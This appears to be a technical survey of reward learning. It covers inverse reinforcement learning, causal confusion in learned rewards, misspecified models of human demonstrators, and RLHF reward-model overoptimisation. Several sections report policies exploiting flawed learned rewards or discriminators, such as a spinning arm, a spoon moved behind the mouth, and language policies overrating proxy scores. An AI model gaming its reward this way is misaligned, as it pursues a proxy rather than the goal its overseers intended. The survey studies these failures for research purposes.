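The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the demonstrator's temperature. The bound grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator departs from the assumed model. The experiments used environments small enough for the researchers to compute everything exactly. For neural-network rewards, Villin and colleagues suggest treating the network's last hidden layer as the known features, but they have not yet tested this.

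## Removing accidental features from learned rewards, from 2022

The theorems on identifiability mostly concern small environments or rewards built from known features. A neural network learns its own features, and it can fit the demonstrations with the wrong ones. One common mistake is to reward nearness to the demonstrated states instead of progress towards the goal. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrated this with a point that has to reach the centre of a plane, using four demonstrations, one from each corner. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else, so it gave no guidance to an agent starting between the arms of the X.

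A network can also reward an accidental feature, such as the red poster over the charger. Researchers call this causal confusion. A chatbot's reward model makes the same kind of error when it favours long answers.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

The most careful evidence comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They studied three simulated tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 runs of a trained policy, varying the share of random actions from none to all. A program then used the true reward to compare every pair of runs, giving 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward network on these comparisons, then trained new policies using the network's output as the reward.

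| Mean of 3 runs | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policies trained on the learned reward | Success of policies trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning does not explain these failures. On Reacher, policies trained on the learned reward received an average total of 45.0 under that reward, while the successful policies trained on the true reward received only 3.4 under it.

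That behaviour was spinning the arm much faster than in any recorded run. In the recordings, fast joint movement was associated with slightly higher true reward, and the network had learned a small bonus for speed. At the new policy's speeds, that bonus became large.

In the feeding task, the network learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance in centimetres. The true reward and a network that uses the signed distance both give −20 to a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth and 0 to a spoon at the mouth. For a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is still −20, but the network gives +20. Few recorded runs went behind the patient's head, so this error hardly affected the network's accuracy.

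Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Reacher policies improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, that the researchers removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant one.
- **Missing inputs.** When the reward network received no information about the food, the new policies brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. A reward network can therefore need information that the policy can do without.
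- **Noisy choices.** Mislabelling about 3% of the comparisons made the policies much worse but barely affected accuracy on held-out data. In one case, a network with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.
- **More data.** Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but on Reacher only from 4.0% to 10.0%.

They also tried penalising policies for leaving the range of the recorded data. They used a discriminator to estimate how far a policy had strayed, but the policies learned to exploit the discriminator's errors too, which made performance even worse.

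These comparisons all came from a fixed set of recordings. Comparing a spinning arm with a successful reach would have exposed the bonus for speed. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for ways to choose more informative comparisons. They built six grid-world tasks with planted accidental features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops. If every good run goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, even though the water would calm wherever the agent stopped.

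Chen and colleagues' method selects the recorded run that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward network, then asks a person to place it in a ranked list. Placing a run among 15 others takes about four questions and yields 15 comparisons, because the rest follow from the ranking. In a task with lava to avoid, policies trained on the resulting rewards averaged 17.7, against 8.7 with ordinary comparisons. Most of the difference came from how many of the five training runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, and the method cannot help if no recorded run separates calm water from the goal.

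### Hiding the next state from the discriminator

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) presented DARL, a method meant to remove two accidental influences on adversarial rewards: the training dynamics and the policy trained alongside the discriminator.

A reward that depends on states and actions can contain potential shaping only if the network implicitly predicts the next state. DARL therefore encodes the state and the action separately as z, and trains the encoders to reveal as little as possible about the next state s'. Another network, q, tries to predict s' from z. The encoders minimise

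classification loss + η × ( E[ log q(s'|z) ] − E[ log q(s̃'|z) ] ),

where s̃' is the next state from a randomly chosen other step. If z reveals nothing about what comes next, q predicts the right and wrong next states equally well and the bracket is zero. If q is accurate enough, the bracket is an upper bound on the mutual information between z and s'. Unlike an ordinary information bottleneck, DARL limits only what helps to predict the next state.

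To reduce dependence on the policy, DARL saves the discriminator every five iterations and averages the rewards from all the saved copies. Luo and colleagues showed why this might help by training GAIL on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. Early discriminators identified poor running well, but the final ones no longer did and gave it more reward than good running, which would mislead a new policy.

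They learned rewards for four simulated robots under normal gravity, then trained new policies under gravity that varied from about half to 1.8 times normal. They measured how often an update to the policy moved the learned and true returns in the same direction. DARL scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on the four robots. State-only AIRL scored between 0.29 and 0.61, and the highest score for any rival was VAIL's 0.87 on Hopper. Each score comes from policies trained on the reward being tested, so the methods were judged on different behaviour. The true returns also favour DARL, whose policies came close to those trained on the true reward. On HalfCheetah, setting η to 0 gave a reward that worked under normal gravity but not under the new gravity.

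The best η was 0.0003 for two of the robots and 1.0 for the four-legged Ant. Engineers without the true reward would have no obvious way to choose η. When the researchers changed the joints' damping as well as gravity, DARL's reward did much worse on Ant than reusing GAIL's old policy.

DARL's penalty amounts to an assumption about the reward, although Luo and colleagues write that the method needs none, because it favours rewards that can be computed without information about the next state. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the data cover cells 1 to 4 and both buttons equally. The reward that penalises the left button requires z to encode only the button, which reveals 0.5 bits about the next cell. The reward for arriving at the charger requires z to encode both the button and whether the cart is in cell 4, which together reveal about 1.3 bits. DARL's penalty would therefore favour the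 left-button reward, which fails after the rewiring. In general, states change gradually, so an encoding that revealed nothing about the next state would reveal little about the current one.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

BC-IRL addresses the X-shaped reward by changing the training objective. Instead of raising the reward of demonstrated behaviour relative to other behaviour, Szot and colleagues adjust the reward so that a policy trained on it acts more like the demonstrator. Each iteration has four steps:

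1. Run the current policy and score the states it visits with the current reward.
2. Update the policy's parameters from θ to θ′ to earn more of that reward.
3. In the demonstrated states, measure the average squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the demonstrator's, E[ (π_θ′(s) − a)² ].
4. Calculate how each parameter of the reward affected this error through the policy update, and adjust the reward to reduce it.

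The behavioural cloning loss is the error in step 3, but it changes only the reward. The policy still learns by trial and error. States that the demonstrator never visited also matter, because their rewards influence the update in step 2. In the point task, the resulting reward rose towards the centre from every direction.

The researchers froze each reward and trained new policies from starting points that did not overlap with the original ones. The final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. But AIRL's reward peaked near the centre, and its policies reached 0.08 with three times as much training. This suggests that AIRL's reward had roughly the right goal but was harder to train policies with. In a version with an obstacle, BC-IRL scored 0.79 ± 0.65 and exact maximum-entropy IRL 0.83 ± 0.01, which is not a meaningful difference.

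The stronger result comes from a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The goals in the 100 demonstrations were inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the hardest test used a cube with 55 cm sides, about 21 times the volume.

| Success on the hardest test, 3 runs | Goals anywhere in the larger cube | Only unfamiliar starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, BC-IRL reward | 76% | 78% |
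| New policy, AIRL reward | 34% | 34% |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | 37% | 42% |
| Cloned policy, without retraining | 35% | 39% |

The success rate with BC-IRL's reward was more than double that with AIRL's. The new policies also trained in the larger cube, which gave them an advantage over the GAIL and cloned policies.

Step 4 only works if the policy update is differentiable with respect to the reward. Szot and colleagues used PPO and note that SAC does not meet this condition, because it uses the reward to train a value estimate and not to update the policy directly. Training was also sensitive to the policy's learning rate. In the original arm task, success was 100% with a good learning rate but at most 64% with the highest one they tried.

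The objective also can't rule out an accidental feature that leads to the right behaviour in the training environment. If the red poster always hangs over the charger, a reward for approaching the poster trains a cart that matches the demonstrations perfectly. The experiments varied starting points and goals but did not separate such a feature from the goal.

### Looking for what demonstrators have in common

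When demonstrators have different habits, comparing them can help to identify accidental features. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep each demonstrator's recordings separate and penalise a reward that fits some demonstrators better than others. For each demonstrator e, they minimise

L_e(φ) + λ ‖ ∇_w L_e(w · φ) ‖², with the gradient evaluated at w = 1.

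L_e is the usual loss on that demonstrator's data, φ is the learned representation, and w is a multiplier on φ. The penalty is positive if changing w slightly from 1 would improve the fit for any demonstrator, and zero only if w = 1 is already the best setting for all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this penalty for ordinary prediction in 2019.

In maximum-entropy IRL, the penalty is the squared difference between each demonstrator's feature totals and the model's. Suppose two demonstrators always reach the charger, but one passes a red poster on 90% of runs and the other on 10%. A model that passes the poster on half of its runs matches the combined data exactly, but its rate differs from each demonstrator's by 0.4. The poster feature therefore adds 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 to the penalty, while the charger feature adds nothing. This pushes the network to drop the poster feature and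 keep the charger feature during training.

If both demonstrators pass the poster on 90% of runs, a model that does the same matches them. The penalty is then zero, so the reward may keep a bonus for the poster. The method can't identify an accidental feature that all demonstrators share, and adding more demonstrators with the same habit would not help.

In a grid world, Ovinnikov and colleagues recorded three groups taking different routes to the same corner. Most of the recordings came from one group. The reward learned without the penalty followed the recorded routes, while the reward learned with it rose more generally towards the goal. They judged this from maps of the reward.

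The retraining tests used simulated robots with changes to properties such as mass and friction. The table shows rewards learned with AIRL and tested on robots with altered body mass. The slope penalty is a gradient penalty.

| True return of new policies, 5 runs | No penalty | Slope penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
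| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The invariance penalty improved greatly on no penalty for most of the robots, but on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah a slope penalty gave most or all of the same gain. The invariance penalty's advantage was clearer when the researchers replaced AIRL with a simpler maximum-entropy method. In those tests, it had the highest average on all five robots.

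These results warrant caution for three reasons. The "different demonstrators" were pretrained policies with random noise added to some of their actions, so the experiment hardly tested differences in habits or preferences. The researchers chose the penalty weights separately for each robot, apparently by the true return, which would not be available in a real application. They also learned the rewards with SAC. Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL rewards learned with SAC transfer badly, so AIRL without a penalty may have been an unusually weak baseline.

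### Asking a language model what the demonstrator wanted

General knowledge can help distinguish a goal from an accidental feature even when every demonstration contains both. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, get this knowledge from the language model GPT-4o. If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the learned reward may not assign a sensible value to modelling clay. A system that compares images might pick a dish scrubber as the closest match to the paintbrush, and one that compares names might pick a toothbrush.

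GIFT gives the language model written descriptions of the demonstrations and of ordinary movements that the person did not prefer. The model infers an intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, it matches each one to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor. The reward of a new trajectory ξ' is then

R( f(ξ') ),

where R is the original, frozen reward and f replaces the new objects with their matches. For the intent "pack art supplies", f replaces the clay with the paintbrush. If the intent were to set aside painting supplies, the clay would be a distractor. The robot's own position and movements stay the same.

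Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They used over 50 objects, split between training and testing. For each scene, they measured how often the reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher, using 250 pairs. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The alternatives matched objects by image, by name, or with GIFT's language model but without inferred intent. GIFT also made fewer matching errors on objects chosen to be misleading, such as a toothbrush beside a paintbrush.

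On a physical robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing modelling clay and storing a phone with the valuables. But neither the simulated nor the physical tests involved training a new policy on the reward, which is the step where Tien and colleagues' accurate rewards failed.

GIFT depends on the language model's judgement. Amin and colleagues warn that the inferred intent may be too broad or too narrow, and that the system cannot yet decline to match an object when it is unsure. They also gave it the correct names of all the objects, which a robot might not be able to identify from its camera images. They derive a limit on the error from matching, but it assumes that objects the language model rates as similar have similar rewards. The limit doesn't apply if the model makes a bad match with high confidence.

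### What each method needs

The methods rely on different kinds of extra information, and their authors tested them on different kinds of change.

| Method | Needs besides demonstrations | Changes tested | If an accidental feature accompanies success in every demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | A penalty weight that suits the task | Gravity and joint damping | May reduce its influence if it helps to predict the next state |
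| BC-IRL | A differentiable policy update | Starting points and goals | May keep it if rewarding it trains the right behaviour |
| Causal invariance | Separate recordings of varied demonstrators | Mass, friction, joint range and motor range | May keep it |
| GIFT | Named objects and a language model | Objects and layouts | Can ignore it if the language model judges it irrelevant |

DARL needs only one training environment, since gravity varied only in the test. This is convenient, but we cannot tell from the recordings whether its penalty removed the right information. Recordings made under several dynamics would provide that evidence, as they do in the identifiability theorems.

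None of the four papers compares its method with the others. Few of their experiments deliberately include accidental features, apart from the misleading objects in GIFT and the unevenly recorded routes in the invariance grid world. Chen and colleagues' tasks would allow a more direct comparison, because a policy can calm the water without reaching the goal.

### Pretrained models as rewards for robots

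Other researchers use a pretrained model as the reward itself. Given images of a robot's attempt and a written description of the task, a vision-language model can estimate how well the robot did. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses such models to generate rewards while a robot is learning. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys models that score how far a robot has progressed through a task. Researchers hope that a model trained on many scenes will already be able to recognise a clean table, so engineers will not have to infer what one looks like from a few demonstrations.

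*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels. The leading general-purpose models of the time generalised unevenly, with large differences in accuracy between robots and between scenes. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained specifically to score robots was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. Broad pretraining therefore did not remove the need for robot data with reliable reward labels.

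In *RoboReward*'s experiments, more accurate reward models trained better policies, both in simulation and on real robots. Tien and colleagues, however, found that accuracy was a poor guide to policy performance. One possible reason is that they measured accuracy on runs generated in the same way as the training data, while the *RoboReward* benchmark covers a variety of robots and scenes. *RoboReward* also reports that small errors in the reward can noticeably affect how much a policy improves, and leaves longer tasks with several stages to future work.

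## Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator, from 2022

A method that infers a reward from behaviour has to assume how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward contains the error, which affects every new situation where engineers use that reward. With more recordings, they can measure the behaviour more precisely, but this does not correct the assumption.

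Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is optimal, entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational. The last two types favour better actions but don't always choose the best one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as if all its later choices would be perfect, whereas an entropy-regularised one takes its later random choices into account. The larger the parameter β, the more consistently a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses the best action.

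Suppose that in the three-state world, where "left" leads to A and "right" to B, the demonstrator goes left on 90% of runs and only states carry reward. An optimal demonstrator would use both buttons only if A and B were equally good. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a temperature of 1, the log-odds of 2.2 mean A is worth 2.4 more than B. If the demonstrator hits the wrong button by accident one time in ten, A is better, but the recordings do not show by how much.

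Rawat and Rust describe another explanation, common in economics, for why a person's choices look random. The person always makes the best choice, but the researcher observes only part of what the person knows.

### Mistaking a limitation for a preference

In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans described several ways a wrong model of a person leads to a wrong reward. If someone walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed, a method that assumes they knew will infer that they like walks rather than coffee. A method that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

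They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person who cared about the task would have done it on the first day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumed noisy rationality inferred with high confidence that the task was worth less to Alice than the effort. When Alice finally did the work, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to the immediate future, never inferred with high confidence that Alice didn't care.

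Accurate predictions can hide such errors. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a theory that they enjoy boring work will be right about 99% of the days. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the theory wrongly predicts that they will ignore it.

Even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour might not be enough to identify what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, whose addiction would keep him smoking in almost any circumstances. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts this behaviour very well, but an assistant that offered him cigarettes would not be helping him.

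### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

One response is to learn both the reward and how the demonstrator makes decisions, choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this does not work.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's entire policy π can accept any pair for which p(R) = π. This rules out no reward, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces π fits every R. Whatever an agent then does on the person's behalf, there is at least one possible reward under which it loses at least half the most it could ever lose.

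A preference for simplicity would normally narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. A program for any acceptable pair becomes a program for π if one adds a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No acceptable pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But short instructions can also turn π into three degenerate pairs, which are then almost as simple as any pair can be. For a driver who always presses the right button in the corridor, they are:

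- **No preferences.** The reward is zero, and the planner presses right whatever the reward is.
- **Perfect rationality.** Each press of the right button earns 1, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Perfect anti-rationality.** Each press of the right button earns −1, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of them involves the charger. Recordings from a second environment do not rule them out. If the driver presses left after the rewiring, the same three constructions apply to the longer policy. Such recordings can, however, resolve the ambiguity that remains when the model of the demonstrator is right.

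They argue that the true pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner would have to reproduce that difference.

There are good objections to parts of this argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the true pair of planner and reward would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages in which basic operations, such as "pick the action with the highest reward", are short. They also only conjecture that the true pair is complex, which could be false if most human biases followed from a few compact principles. But neither objection addresses another of their results, that the exact opposite of a person's true reward is always about as simple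 as the true one. This is because reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes one short instruction and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

In practice, nobody has to rely on simplicity alone. We can exclude the anti-rational pair by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, and the reward for pressing buttons by assuming that the reward depends on states. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend assumptions of this kind, which they call normative because behaviour alone cannot establish them. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. IRL is still possible under the theorem, but the assumptions about human error have to come from outside the recordings.

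### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong each standard model can be before the reward is wrong too. Let f be the model that a method assumes, and g the way the demonstrator actually turns rewards into policies. With unlimited data, the method finds a reward R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires f to give an equivalent reward when it is correct, and to be able to explain any behaviour that g produces. "Equivalent" can mean that both rewards have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

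| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action sometimes occurs and the best ones are the most frequent | Wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | Wrong entropy weight, and some others with no simple description | Wrong entropy weight |

The Boltzmann model therefore works for a demonstrator who makes random mistakes, but not for one like Alice, who usually takes the worse action. A wrong temperature only rescales the reward. In the three-state example, assuming a temperature of 2 instead of 1 doubles the estimated advantage of A from 2.4 to 4.9. This is harmless on its own, but it can cause trouble if engineers add the learned reward to another one, such as a penalty for energy use, because the balance between the two will be wrong.

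None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that even nearly correct values do not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although in 2022 they had thought that such values would presumably give one.

### A small error in the discount factor

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the problem using an agent that can go straight to a finish or stop on the way. Suppose the direct route earns 1 and both steps of the detour earn 0. The demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, so the log-odds of the direct route are 1. The method incorrectly uses 0.89 for the demonstrator's discount factor.

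One reward that fits gives 1 for the direct route, −178 for going to the stop and +200 for going on to the finish. With the assumed discount factor of 0.89, the detour is worth −178 + 0.89 × 200 = 0, so this reward predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly. With the demonstrator's real discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −178 + 0.9 × 200 = 2, so a new agent that uses the real factor will prefer the detour and earn no true reward.

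The theorem covers every environment where actions make some difference, and any two different discount factors. The error is a STARC distance, scaled so that rewards with opposite rankings are 1 apart. However close the discount factors are, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5, the typical distance between two unrelated rewards.

The same limit applies to errors in the assumed dynamics. Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose the true reward is −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each of the two diagonal moves, with the signs reversed for moves left. Pressing "right" earns 1 on average, so the demonstrator presses it. A method that assumes the grid is not slippery will infer that the demonstrator prefers moving straight right. On a grid that is not slippery, an agent trained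 on that inferred reward keeps going right and loses 1 at every step, while going left would have earned 1.

Tiny errors in the policy can also reverse the inferred reward. A demonstrator who prefers one of two buttons by 0.01 presses it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference presses it 49.75% of the time. Excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem, because a reward can be large and still consist mostly of potential shaping.

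### How much the worst cases matter

The theorems describe possible outcomes, which may not be typical. The reward of −178 followed by +200 is a strange explanation for a simple choice. If the method allowed only rewards between −10 and 10, the error of 0.01 could shift the comparison between the routes by at most 0.1, and the new agent would still go straight to the finish. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

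Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But their conclusion was more hopeful because, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked this in control tasks with simulated and human data.

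Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. The proof also measures error by the numerical difference between rewards, which can be small even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The disagreement is mostly about whether the data determine the reward. Skalse and Abate's discount-factor theorem depends on potential shaping, which cannot be added if only one reward fits the data. Recording demonstrations in several environments or restricting the reward to known features should therefore also make IRL less sensitive to a wrong model of the demonstrator.

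A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, cited in Skalse and Abate's later synthesis, used many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. Other researchers have built hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk into IRL. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data, but concluded that the approach faced significant practical difficulties. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it required either tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to noisily rational.

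### Ranked demonstrations

Another option is to stop assuming that the demonstrations are good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward network with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that better demonstrations get higher total rewards. It gets thousands of comparisons from about a dozen demonstrations by comparing short clips from them. The researchers then freeze the reward and train a new policy on it. If the network learns what separates bad play from mediocre play, its reward may favour excellent play that nobody demonstrated.

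They tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations each from partly trained agents. They hid the score display from the network.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
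| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In five of them, the learned reward tracked the true score well, even for play much better than the demonstrations. In Q*bert, which was not one of the five, the policy found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for luring an enemy off the edge, so its huge score is weak evidence about the reward. In Pong, the reward favoured long games over winning.

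The rankings in these tests came from the true score. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations from videos instead, 63 to 88% of their comparisons were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by how long the demonstrating agent had trained, which requires an agent that is improving. The results were mostly comparable to those from true rankings.

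T-REX still needs a model of people, but the model now describes whoever ranks the demonstrations. If the workers ranking them consistently preferred flashy play, the network would learn to reward it.

### A demonstrator with different dynamics

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner whose environment differs from the demonstrator's, such as a self-driving car that learns from recordings of another model of car. The learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did. Compared with a learner whose demonstrator shared its dynamics, it loses at most

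γ × (largest reward) × (difference in dynamics) / (1 − γ)².

The difference in dynamics is the largest total change in transition probabilities for any state and action. If 1% of the probability moves from one outcome to another, the difference is 0.02. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, the loss is at most 1.8, while the highest possible total reward is 10.

This bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the bound concerns imitation. It limits the loss of a policy that copies the demonstrator's visits in the learner's own environment, and does not cover reusing the learned reward in a third environment. A heavier car may also be unable to reproduce the visits, and Viano and colleagues give a rank condition for when a learner can.

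Their robust method trains the policy against an opponent that sometimes replaces the policy's actions. This has the same effect as training for the worst dynamics within a certain distance of the learner's own. The method was more stable than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL in small and continuous environments. Engineers do not need to know the demonstrator's dynamics, but they have to decide how large a mismatch to prepare for.

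### Limits on how bad the demonstrators are

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of the demonstrator with a stated upper limit, ε, on how much reward each demonstrator's behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

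For example, someone presses the first of three buttons 60% of the time, the third 40% of the time and the second never. The true reward is 1 for the first button and 0 for the others, so this person loses 0.4 per press on average, and ε is 0.4. If the reward were 1 for only the second button, the loss would be 1, so the method excludes that reward. If it were 1 for only the third, the loss would be 0.6, which is also too high. The method keeps the true reward, but it also keeps a reward of 1/3 for every button, which Kim and colleagues need further rules to exclude.

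Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can recover rewards for which the ideal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. In that case, the demonstrators' mistakes must vary enough and the stated limits must be nearly exact. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where their error bound becomes as small as desired, while the error of maximum-entropy and ranking methods stays fixed. Ranking methods also cannot use two equally good demonstrators who specialise in different tasks.

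The method depends heavily on the stated limits. In the example, an ε of 0.3 would exclude the true reward, while an ε of 1 would exclude nothing. Companies may be able to estimate such limits for workers they have already tested, but it is unclear how to estimate them for ordinary human behaviour.

### Beliefs as well as preferences

Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey covers methods for inferring beliefs as well as preferences. In the models it describes, people maximise expected reward according to what they believe their actions will lead to. A demonstrator with false beliefs can therefore be perfectly rational and still cause a method that assumes accurate beliefs to infer the wrong reward, as in the example of the closed cafe.

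In the three-state world, suppose the demonstrator believes that each button works as labelled with probability q and otherwise leads to the other state. With a temperature of 1, the log-odds of "left" are

0.9 × (2q − 1) × d,

where d is how much more A is worth than B to the demonstrator. Log-odds of 9 fit someone who is certain about the buttons and values A by 10 more. They fit equally well if q is 0.75 and d is 20. They also fit a q of 0.25 and a d of −20, which describes someone who prefers B and is wrong about which button leads there. Behaviour in this world reveals only the product of belief and preference, so researchers have to assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate or measure them separately, for instance by asking what each button does.

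## Bottlenecks and adversarial training in language-model reward models, from 2022

Developers of language models usually fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula, rather than inferring a reward from behaviour alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fine-tune a language model on written demonstrations, then train the reward model, and finally freeze the reward model and train the language model to score highly on it. In that last stage, developers routinely carry out the retraining test, but without the true reward to score the result.

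### What changes when the reward scores text

In most RLHF, an episode has one step, with the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action. There are no transition dynamics to change, so the problem that made many learned rewards fail in maze and ant tasks doesn't arise. Potential shaping reduces to a bonus that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons can't reveal this bonus because both answers share the prompt, but it is harmless because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Dynamics matter again in long conversations and in tasks with tools, where a user or a program supplies part of the next state.

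Coverage is a far bigger problem here than in the corridor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10^1000 possible answers of 200 tokens. People can compare only a tiny fraction of them, so the reward of nearly every answer depends on how the network generalises. The network is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer is changed to output a single number. It encodes grammar, facts and tone, which helps with unfamiliar answers, but it also encodes accidental features such as length and formatting.

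Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. Developers usually limit this by maximising

average reward − β × KL( policy ‖ starting model ),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be trained against a reward model before the training does harm. Paying people to judge every intermediate policy would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy for a smaller model's score and tracked its gold score.

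They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score's gain:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

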